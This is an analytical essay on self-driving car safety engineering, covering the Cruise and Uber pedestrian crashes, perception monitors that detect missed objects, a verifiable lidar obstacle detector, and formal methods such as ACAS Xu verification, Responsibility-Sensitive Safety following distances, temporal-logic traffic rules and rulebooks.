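Cruise's leaders thought no one could reasonably have planned for the crash. The chief executive reportedly called it an "edge case". When engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until the cars could better detect people near or under them, he and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it. Staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and one argued that nobody would expect the pedestrian to flip over a neighbouring car into their lane. In its public statement, Cruise said its car "unavoidably struck her".

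Koopman replies that the crash still happened, and that these judgements will not prevent similar ones. A driverless car will regularly meet dangerous situations that other people have caused, and it has to respond reasonably to most of them. In his view, developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

The specification could have covered this crash without describing its exact sequence. Cruise has a point that the sequence was hard to foresee, since engineers could list thousands of scenarios without including a pedestrian who stops in the next lane, gets hit, rolls over a car and lands with one leg in the air. But it is easy to foresee that a person hit by a car may end up under it, however they got there, and that someone standing in the path of a moving car may get hit and end up somewhere else. Designers can write rules for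 broad classes of situations like these instead of waiting for each exact scenario, and those rules can cover accidents that nobody imagined.

A broad rule that made a car brake whenever someone stood in the next lane would slow its progress through a city. A rule that made it stay put after hitting a possible person would slow it much less, since such collisions are rare. The case that Cruise should have foreseen the dragging is therefore stronger than the case that it should have foreseen the first impact.

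### Neither was a simple failure to sense

Both cars' computers had evidence of the pedestrian, so their internal states differed from those an empty street would have produced. Better sensors alone might not have helped. A test that counted only whether Uber's system reported an object would have given it a good score in Tempe, because it reported one for most of the 5.6 seconds. Both cars' software failed to use what it had recorded a moment earlier. Uber's software discarded the woman's past positions because of a deliberate rule, while Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian it had followed for half a minute and did not treat her disappearance as a warning.

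But the same improvement wouldn't have fixed both. In Tempe, the classification determined the predicted path, so a classifier that reliably recognised pedestrians might have saved the woman's life. In San Francisco, Exponent found that the unstable classification played no part in the car's decision to move after the impact. The software would have treated a pedestrian and an unknown object the same way, and its estimate of her location was what mattered. The two designs also erred in opposite directions when the situation was unclear, with Uber's holding back from braking in case the danger wasn't real and Cruise's moving the car without first confirming that it was safe.

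Koopman argues that Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early, and that someone in the car could have prevented the dragging. That seems likely, since an attentive person who felt the impact would have stopped to look. However, the operator Uber had put in its car for much the same purpose was looking at her phone.

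## Can a system be made to notice what it has missed?

A driverless car has no operator to catch what its software overlooks, so developers add runtime monitors, which watch a system in operation and react when a condition is broken. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers would like to monitor the probability that the detector has missed someone, but a car can't measure that directly while it drives. It has to use substitutes, such as disagreement between several networks, or the weather and time of day, which affect how well a detector works. How much a monitor can catch depends on how well the information it adds distinguishes a street with a missed pedestrian from an empty one.

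### Disagreement between sensors

Comparing the object lists of different sensors can reveal that one sensor has missed an object, but not if every sensor missed it or only one sensor covers that area. A disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. If only the lidar reports a pedestrian, the other sensors may have missed someone, or the lidar may have reported a person who isn't there.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, asked how many faults a set of such checks can identify. They adapted a theory from the 1960s about computers whose processors test one another. A system is "t-diagnosable" if the results of the checks always identify every faulty part, as long as no more than t parts are faulty. This requires at least 2t + 1 parts, and at least t others must check each part. Identifying one faulty sensor therefore takes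 at least three sensors, and identifying two takes at least five.

Even five processors may not be enough. In one example, five processors stand in a ring and each checks the next. If only processor 1 is faulty, the results always identify it. But suppose that processor 1 fails 5's check, processor 3 fails 2's check, and the other checks pass. The faulty processors could be 1 and 3, or they could be 1 and 2, with 2 wrongly failing a healthy 3. Telling these cases apart requires more checks.

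In their later work, Antonante and colleagues applied the theory to Baidu's Apollo in a simulator. They compared six pairs of outputs from the camera, lidar, radar and the software that combines them, looking each time for missing or phantom objects, wrong positions and wrong labels. The number of faults that these 18 checks were guaranteed to identify depended on how reliable each check was:

- If a check always fails when either output is wrong, the guarantee covers up to five faults.
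- If a check may pass when both outputs are wrong, it covers three.
- If a check may pass whenever anything is wrong, it covers none.

The researchers describe the last kind of check as the easiest to build. The guarantee therefore depends on a property of the checks that engineers would have to establish separately. If two sensors miss the same pedestrian, the most favourable case does not hold.

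The monitors were still good at detecting whether anything was wrong. For most versions, over 90 per cent of alarms were correct, and they caught more than 80 per cent of the faulty moments. These figures come from a small set of simulated scenes and include phantom objects and wrong positions as well as misses, so they don't measure how often the monitors catch a missed pedestrian.

A further test shows that comparing sensors is useful but limited. A deer crossed the road in front of the car, and the radar detected it but the camera did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. Because the camera and lidar both missed it, their lists agreed, and the monitor reported no fault for a few metres. The car would have been safe if it had stopped at the first alarm, but might have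 carried on if it had waited for the alarm to persist.

### Consistency over time and physical plausibility

A monitor can also compare the system's current list of objects with recent ones. If a pedestrian disappears from the list without walking out of view or behind something, the system has probably missed them. This check catches pedestrians whom the system detects and then loses, as Cruise's software did, but not those it never detects.

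*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor of this kind on a camera detector in a simulator. Its rule was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one failure, low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector lost a pedestrian it had already reported.

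The catch rate of 94 per cent is impressive but overstates the monitor's ability, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure if the detector's output broke the same rule that they had built the monitor to check. In both of the failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule about pedestrians never applied. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that forbids labelling a true pedestrian as a statue. This rule could help with testing, because a simulator has the true label of every object. A car on the road doesn't have those labels, so it couldn't check the rule in traffic.

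Using more history also slightly improves a monitor that reads a detector's internal values. Yatbaz and colleagues set theirs to catch 95 per cent of the frames in which the detector missed something. Giving the monitor four frames instead of one reduced the share of other frames it wrongly flagged from 82 to 76 per cent.

A system can also check whether its outputs are physically possible. A pedestrian can't jump 20 metres between frames, and the car can't have moved further than its engine and brakes permit. Such checks take little computation and catch many wrong positions, speeds and labels. They are much weaker at catching missed objects, because an object the system hasn't detected has no position or speed to check.

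### Unfamiliar scenes

Some monitors compare the current scene with the detector's training data and raise an alarm if it looks too different. They can catch a miss caused by something unusual, such as a strange vehicle or a person in a costume, even if every sensor misses the object. But they also raise alarms for harmless novelties, and they don't help when the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street.

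The measured results are fairly weak. One method that Yatbaz and colleagues tried for comparison measured how far a frame's internal values lay from those of training frames without misses. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it rated the frame with the miss as more suspicious about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Zimmermann and colleagues expected their monitor, which adds a second vision model, to cope with unfamiliar images too, because the two models' internal values should then diverge. They tested it on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and pictures of bad weather, without changing the alarm threshold. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector found an average of only 34 per cent of the people. The figure for bad weather, which is more relevant to driving, was 71 per cent, compared with 65 to 68 per cent for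 the alternatives. This was an improvement, but the detector still missed nearly three in ten people in bad-weather images that the monitor had passed as safe.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these sources of information. A "function monitor" compares the lists of objects that several neural networks detect in a zone around the car, which grows with the car's speed. An "anomaly monitor" looks for objects or behaviour unlike the training data. If the networks disagree, the car is meant to exclude the one that differs from the others. If the scene is unfamiliar, the car is meant to switch to a simpler detector that uses no machine learning, or to stop.

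The researchers fitted the monitors to a Volkswagen ID.3 and drove it in a car park. In the first test, they placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network assigned it to no vehicle class, so the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. In the second test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the software on a recording of the test, the monitor no longer raised an alarm for the same scene.

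These are demonstrations, with no catch rate or false alarm rate. The first used two networks, enough to reveal a disagreement but too few to outvote the wrong one. The second shows that the software can learn a scene it has already recorded. However, removing the alarm helps only if the car's normal software then stops for the person, and the researchers evaluated each monitor separately. They had not yet validated the switch to the simpler detector.

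### A second, simpler detector

A simpler detector can be worth having even if it does much less than a neural network, because engineers can prove what it will find. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first narrows the definition of detection to what a car needs to avoid a collision. The car needs the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car can't cross without hitting it, but not whether the obstacle is a pedestrian or a postbox. Underestimating the distance only makes the car brake early, but overestimating it is dangerous, so that error must have a known limit.

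They then analysed Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry instead of machine learning. A spinning lidar sends out a stack of beams at fixed angles, and on an empty road the lower ones hit the ground at increasing distances. The algorithm works up the stack, calculating the slope between successive points. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the point and everything above it as part of an obstacle.

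The resulting "detectability model" states exactly when this works. For an upright obstacle on flat ground, the algorithm detects it if at least two beams hit it. If only one beam does, the line from the last point on the ground up to that hit must be steeper than the threshold. The height of a beam at distance D is

H − D × tan θ

where H is the height of the sensor and θ is the beam's downward angle. The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle must be taller to be sure of detection further away. For example, beams a fifth of a degree apart are about 17 cm apart at 50 metres, and an obstacle there about 35 cm tall will always catch two of them. Further versions of the model allow for sloping surfaces, hills, obstacles with a gap beneath them and measurement noise. With the lidar on Waymo's cars, the minimum height stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres.

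Engineers can turn this into a speed limit. They choose the lowest obstacle that the car must avoid, use the model to find the distance at which detection is certain, and subtract a small margin. The safe speed is then

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where D is the remaining distance, a is the car's deceleration and L is the delay before it brakes. In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues assumed an obstacle 75 cm tall, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The safe speed was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h, which implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The delay is optimistic, since the slowest calculations they measured took nearly 0.05 seconds and real brakes need time to build up pressure. The same formula gives lower speeds in less favourable conditions.

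| Conditions | Distance available to stop | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 21.1 m | 64 km/h |
| Half-second delay | 21.1 m | 52 km/h |
| Half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road | 21.1 m | 40 km/h |
| Half-second delay and haze that cuts the lidar's range to 10 m | 9.9 m | 32 km/h |

Perception Simplex puts this detector alongside a normal driving system. The neural networks drive the car, and the simple detector checks their object list. If it finds an obstacle that the networks have missed and the car could hit, the car brakes. The guarantee is that a car below the safe speed will never hit a stationary obstacle of at least the chosen height because the networks missed it. This holds under three conditions:

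- Every beam that hits something within range must return a signal, which may not happen in fog, rain or dust, or on very reflective, transparent or light-absorbing surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which means about 17 cm at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, so objects within about seven metres of Waymo's roof sensor need other sensors.

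The proof covers how the algorithm separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that filter out false detections. Those steps could presumably also remove a real object.

To test the guarantee, Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle in the car's path, at starting speeds of 5 to 40 metres per second and distances of 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the networks' output. Below the safe speed, the car crashed only where braking from the start couldn't have prevented it, but above that speed it crashed more often than with immediate braking.

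They also ran the simple detector on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo, with 7,565 labelled objects that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison suggested that the detector had missed 163 of them. The researchers inspected each one and concluded that in 153 cases the label was too large or in the wrong place. In the other ten, the detector had found the vehicle but split it into two parts, so no misses remained. The same object is labelled again in each frame, so the number of separate objects is much smaller than 7,565, but the result still strongly supports the model in good weather.

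The guarantee is this field's best example of deriving a precise detector requirement from a harm, but it covers little of that harm. It excludes a pedestrian who steps into the road, because they are moving, and someone lying in the road, because they are well below 75 cm. Lowering the height limit would include people on the ground, but it would also shorten the range and reduce the speed.

The simple detector also intervenes only when an obstacle is missing from the networks' list. If the networks have detected the obstacle, the detector does nothing, even if the car is about to hit it. It would therefore probably not have saved the woman in Tempe, because Uber's software had detected an object but predicted its path wrongly.

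### When every channel fails together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several channels fail at once. Fog, for example, hides pedestrians from the camera, and according to Bansal and colleagues, dense fog can cut a lidar's range to a hundredth of its normal value. A range of 100 metres would shrink to one metre, too short for a beam from the roof to reach the ground. The neural network and the simple detector would then fail together because they depend on the same lidar. The car would have to recognise the fog by other means and stop.

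An unusual shape can have a similar effect in clear weather. For example, the camera and lidar networks may both miss an overturned truck if neither was trained on examples of one.

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, say that cameras, lidar and radar provide overlapping but not equivalent information. Their method for comparing vehicle designs combines the sensors' scores with a formula in which three sensors rated 0.9 together reach 0.999. They warn that this figure isn't a probability and that engineers must model common causes of failure separately. The warning matters because 0.999 looks like the chance that at least one of three independent sensors works. Weast's proposal to test two sensing channels separately depends on the same kind of independence.

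Common causes limit what any monitor that relies on disagreement can detect. Suppose a camera misses 5 pedestrians in every 100, and the lidar also misses one of those five. Comparing the two can reveal at most four of the camera's five misses. If engineers then improve the camera so that it misses only two pedestrians, including the one the lidar misses, the car is safer, but the comparison can now reveal at most half of the camera's misses.

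Information from outside the car can help in some cases where all its sensors miss something for the same reason. For example, a roadside camera may detect a child hidden by a parked van from every sensor on the car. Aslam and colleagues regard data from roadside sensors and other vehicles as a useful supplement, but a car can't depend on it because it isn't available everywhere.

### The cost of false alarms

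A monitor that wrongly raises an alarm only once in 1,000 decisions will still raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or 36 times an hour, if it makes ten decisions a second. A car that braked hard each time would be unusable, and other drivers would run into the back of it. To keep false alarms down to one in 1,000 hours of driving, the monitor could raise a false alarm only once in 36 million decisions.

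The ratio of false to correct alarms also matters. If the detector makes a dangerous miss once in 1,000 hours, a monitor that raises 36 false alarms an hour will raise 36,000 for every miss it could catch. Uber suppressed braking for a second because it was worried about false alarms.

Tests of monitors are usually too short to measure rates this low. Yang and Wang had no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which they consider strong evidence, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent of runs. At that rate, if each run lasted a minute, there would be a false alarm about every 28 minutes.

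Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car brakes. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen only about once in three years of continuous driving. But false alarms tend to persist from frame to frame, as misses do, so the gain is much smaller. Waiting for two more frames also delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres.

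Restricting what the monitor checks probably helps more. Perception Simplex considers only obstacles that the car could hit before it stops, and in the Waymo recordings these were about 8 per cent of the labelled objects within the model's range. The car can also react more mildly. Easing off the accelerator for a few seconds does little harm if the alarm is false, and it shortens the stopping distance if the alarm is correct. But if false alarms were as frequent as they were with the monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built, the car would drive slowly nearly all the time.

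### Finding misses afterwards

Developers can find many misses after the drive, when a few seconds' delay no longer matters. Suppose a detector first reports a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, standing in the middle of the lane. She was almost certainly there a second earlier, so engineers can mark the earlier frames in the recording where the detector missed her. People can also label recordings by hand, or developers can use a larger program that is too slow to run in the car and that interprets earlier frames using later ones. These misses become training examples and test cases.

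This works well for improving a detector, but it gives a biased estimate of how often the detector fails. The Connected Dependability Cage records data when one of its monitors raises an alarm, so it doesn't record a miss that triggers neither monitor. Tracing objects backwards has a similar weakness, since it finds only people the detector eventually reported.

The bias can make progress look greater than it is. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 misses a month and its monitors catch 600 of them. The developers retrain the detector on those 600 and cut misses of that kind to 60 a month, a fall of 90 per cent in their records. But the other 400 misses haven't changed, so the real total has fallen by only 54 per cent, from 1,000 to 460, and the monitors can't detect most of those that remain.

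A better estimate comes from labelling a random sample of all driving, whether or not anything raised an alarm. Bansal and colleagues chose their 16 recordings at random, but had to limit the number because people checked the suspected misses by hand. Labels need checking too, because nearly all of the apparent misses in their study were labelling errors. Without that check, the measured miss rate would have been about 2 per cent instead of zero. It is harder to find people the labels omit. A labeller works from the same recordings as the detector, so a person who left no trace in the sensor data won't appear in the labels either, and the miss won't be counted.

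## Can safe behaviour be stated as formal rules and proved?

Even with a complete and correct list of objects, a car can follow too closely or brake too late. Tests show how it behaves only in the situations somebody tries. A mathematical proof can cover every situation of a certain kind, so some engineers write safe behaviour as formal rules and try to prove that a system obeys them. One of the best-known attempts comes from aviation.

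### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, the system advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation beforehand and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for an aircraft's computer, so researchers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes.

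Seven values define the whole problem for these networks: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories has its own network, so each network takes only the other five values as input.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that the networks should have and presents a solver built to check them. The table shows seven. The other three each concerned a single network, and all held.

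| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Held on 41, no answer in time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, broken on 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Held on all |
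| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Held |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken |

Each node in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Fixing which of the 300 nodes pass on zero reduces the network to a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. But there are 2^300 combinations, far too many to try. The solver instead searches for an input that breaks the property, and fixes whether a node passes on zero only when it has to. Fixing about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to determine the rest. If the search ends without finding such an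 input, the property holds for every input in the stated range, apart from a small risk that rounding errors have made the result wrong.

Two of the properties failed, for different reasons. The last one listed failed because of a real mismatch between a network and the original table, which the researchers expected to fix by retraining. The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they can rate "clear of conflict" poorly even when the intruder is far away. The fault there was in the property, so the check also served as validation.

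Solvers have since become much faster. The first property alone took about 110 hours of computing in 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that includes the same ten properties as 186 checks, each limited to 116 seconds.

### From good advice to no collisions

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, and none of them is "the aircraft do not collide". The system revises its advice every second, and whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft respond to it.

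Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether a sequence of the networks' advice could lead from a safe distance to a near-collision. They started from every near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid. They also generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

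Within a minute, the search found near-collisions, and they still happened when the researchers replayed them without the rounding. In one, the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path. The researchers could prove there were no near-collisions only for the version with rounding, and only when the unmanned aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). That proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes.

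These were prototype networks, and other versions have done better. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves the safety of simplified networks inspired by early versions of the system, within limits on how the aircraft accelerate and turn. The prototype's failure is also a good argument for formal methods. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When the aircraft started at different heights, the batches averaged 0.07 near-collisions each, so most found none and would have suggested that the system was safe. The backward search found such cases quickly because "less than 500 feet apart" is already a statement about measurable quantities.

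### Where the proof begins

All these proofs start from the seven values, after another part of the system has detected the intruder and measured its distance, direction and speed. If the sensors miss the intruder, the networks get no values for it, and the proofs offer no protection even though they are still valid.

A similar proof for a pedestrian detector would have to begin "for every image that contains a pedestrian". But a pedestrian has no definition in terms of pixels, whereas "an intruder directly ahead" can be defined as a range of angles.

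Researchers can formally state narrower properties. The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a simplified object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that the detector still reports the object in a given image after any change to the pixels within a set limit. Such a proof is useful because it rules out failures caused by slight noise, but it covers only small variations on the chosen images. A proof about one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't extend to a photograph of the same person two steps further on. The proof for the verified lidar detector covers more cases, for stationary obstacles in good conditions, because its designers could define an obstacle by height and distance.

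### A following distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known set of formal rules for cars. The three developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology that belonged to Intel. Weast uses RSS to decide which sensor errors count as failures. RSS starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

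RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the car beside it swerves into it.

The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum following distance:

max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2c))

- v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car.
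- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the hardest that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car must apply after that.
- c is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at c. During the response time, the rear car is still accelerating and covers vρ + aρ²/2. It then brakes at b and covers another (v + ρa)²/(2b) before stopping. The front car covers u²/(2c) before it stops, so the required gap is the rear car's total distance minus that distance.

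Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 3 m/s² and c is 8 m/s². If b is 4 m/s², the minimum distance is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43 metres

If b is 6 m/s², the braking term falls to 38.5 metres and the minimum distance to 24 metres.

A car following this rule can be proved not to hit the one in front. As long as the gap is larger than the minimum, the cars can't be touching. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the rear car must respond as the formula describes and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. The formula allows enough room for this in the worst case, so the cars don't collide, and the same argument applies again from the new safe position. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for cars in the same lane with KeYmaera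 X, a program for proving theorems about systems that move.

The proof holds whether b is 4 or 6 m/s², so choosing between them is a judgement about acceptable risk. At 6 m/s², the car follows 1.2 seconds behind the one in front, which suits busy traffic, but it relies on being able to brake that hard on whatever road it is on, and the driver behind has to cope with that braking. At 4 m/s², it follows 2.2 seconds behind and never has to brake so hard, but other drivers will keep pulling into the gap.

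The same applies to c, as the table shows for the same speed and response time.

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Minimum gap with b = 4 m/s² | Minimum gap with b = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 24 m |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 29 m |
| No limit (the front car stops dead) | 68 m | 49 m |

A car that keeps the 24-metre gap is safe only if the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 28 km/h without breaking any rule. The rear car can't rule this out, because it can't measure how good the front car's brakes are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that setting c very high would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to set these values.

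The other four rules also need similar judgements. The rule about cutting in, for instance, depends on where assertive driving ends and aggressive driving begins. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls this distinction fundamentally social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Many traffic rules are about the order of events, which a distance formula can't express. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of these methods, gives the example that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. Read literally, this is too weak, because a car could stop at the line for a second and then drive through the red light. A stricter version is:

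G((red ∧ behind) → (behind U green))

G means "always", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and U means "until". The formula means that whenever the light is red and the car is behind the line, the car stays behind the line until the light is green. In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the light to turn green at some point, so a car waiting at a light stuck on red would break the rule. A weaker form of "until" avoids this unintended result by dropping that requirement.

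Writing a rule this precisely exposes such slips, and a computer can then check recorded drives against it. Some versions of the notation also measure the size of a violation, so crossing the line by ten centimetres counts for less than crossing it by a car's length. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and tested them on public traffic data. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formalised rules to find those that conflict.

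The red-light rule works well because nearly every word in it refers to something a car can measure. Suppose lawmakers add "but make way for an ambulance if it is safe to do so".

| Words in the rule | A possible measurable version | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "red light" | The camera reports red for the signal marked on the map | Very little, if the camera is right |
| "ambulance" | A vehicle of that type with its siren or blue lights on | Whether one on the far side of the junction counts |
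| "make way" | The ambulance has a gap at least 3 metres wide | How far the car may cross the line to create the gap |
| "safe" | No predicted path comes within 2 metres of the car | Whose paths to predict, how far ahead, and how unlikely a collision must be |

As with "cutting in", an engineer who fills in these numbers supplies much of the rule's meaning.

### Ranking the rules

The ambulance also creates a conflict, because the car may have to cross the line on red to let it through. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) deals with conflicts by ranking the rules. Each rule in a "rulebook" measures how badly an outcome violates it, for example in metres over the line or seconds of delay. The software compares two plans on the most important rule first, and considers a lower rule only if the plans tie on those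 above it. The company nuTonomy used this method on its self-driving cars.

Suppose the car can wait, which delays the ambulance by a minute, or edge two metres over the line, which delays it by five seconds. Neither plan leads to a collision. If the red-light rule ranks higher, the car waits, even if that delays the ambulance by ten minutes. If the ambulance rule ranks higher, the car crosses the line, even to save one second. Most people would want something in between, which a strict ranking of these two measures can't provide. Designers could add exceptions or count short delays as zero, but they would then have to choose more numbers. They could also leave the two rules unranked, but then the rulebook may not determine which plan to choose.

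Rulebooks are still a clear improvement on unranked goals, because anyone can read the order of the rules and object to it. Cruise's design for how its cars behaved after a collision amounted to a trade-off between staying put and clearing the lane. With a rulebook, a reviewer could have seen which came first, though it would not have helped the car detect the person lying underneath it.

### What the guarantees take for granted

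Formal rules for driving refer to things such as the car in front, traffic lights and ambulances. They assume the autonomous car has already detected everything that matters and measured each object's position and speed accurately enough.

Researchers do not always state this assumption. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems that combine software with physical machinery. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions behind them, and gave each assumption one or more labels. Sensing and perception made up 8.5 per cent of the labels, while the mathematical model of the system made up 54 per cent. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet perception assumptions were less prominent behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees.

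The review also describes a paper that does this well. Its guarantee holds only if no more than a set number of measurements go missing in any run of a given length. Engineers can test this limit, which resembles the one Czarnecki and Kuwajima derived for consecutive frames missed by a detector. Li and colleagues want other researchers to state similar limits, including the minimum detection rate their guarantees depend on.

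The percentages are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions by hand, and they warn that they may have counted some assumptions about perception under their broad label for modelling. Their choice of papers with explicit guarantees probably under-represents work on perception, and some authors may have left assumptions out to save space. The review shows a gap in published research but doesn't measure how often deployed systems have the same gap.

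### Roads that the car cannot see

A formal rule can cover pedestrians hidden behind a parked van by assuming that someone may be there, but a rule that must prevent every collision would require very low speeds. To stop for someone who steps out three metres ahead, the car from the stopping-distance example must be travelling at no more than about 14 km/h. At one metre, the limit is about 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace.

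Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, point out that a car may be unable to guarantee safety when part of its surroundings is hidden, because it might have to stay still until it had seen the whole hidden area. They therefore require only that the probability of staying safe be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk that the designers choose to tolerate. Their method estimates this probability for each position and speed by running many simulations. If the probability falls below the target, the method adjusts the car's acceleration to bring it back up.

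They tested the method in a simulator, at a junction where pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck at random times. In one test, the car began about 120 metres away at 22 km/h, with a tolerated risk of 5 per cent. It avoided a collision in 49 of 50 runs and took 23.5 seconds on average. A more cautious controller, which braked whenever it estimated any risk, was also safe in 49 runs but took 31.4 seconds. A car that kept its speed was safe in only 37.

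The method balanced safety and speed better than the alternatives, but a 5 per cent risk would be far too high on a real street, where it could mean a collision at one truck in 20. Fifty runs are also far too few to test a tolerable risk, such as one in a million. The guarantee also assumes that the designers know how often pedestrians appear and how fast they walk, and the simulated car always detected a pedestrian who was in view.

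The paper does show how the form of the requirement has to change. "Do not hit a pedestrian" becomes "keep the probability of hitting a pedestrian below ε". Someone has to choose ε because no proof can, and a value that seems acceptable beside a parked truck may not be acceptable outside a school.

### The case for explicit assumptions

Supporters of formal rules can reply that every driver makes such assumptions without stating them, for example that the car in front won't brake like a racing car. Weast argues that expressions such as "safe distance" and "cautiously" stand for unwritten rules that differ from country to country. RSS turns them into values that anyone can inspect and that regulators can adjust to local expectations. Weast's employer owned Mobileye, so he had an interest in the model's success, but this part of the argument is sound. A regulator can ask why b is 6 and not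 4, and can calculate how the change would affect following distances. After a crash, investigators can check whether the front car braked harder than c. They could hardly do the same with a neural network that had learned its following distance from examples.

Explicit rules would probably have helped in Tempe too. Weast suggests that when a car keeps changing its classification of an object, as it did with the woman in Tempe, it should plan for the worst reasonable behaviour of anything the object might be. It is less clear that RSS would have helped in San Francisco. None of its five rules mentions a person already under the car, and a proof that a car avoids collisions doesn't cover what it does after one.

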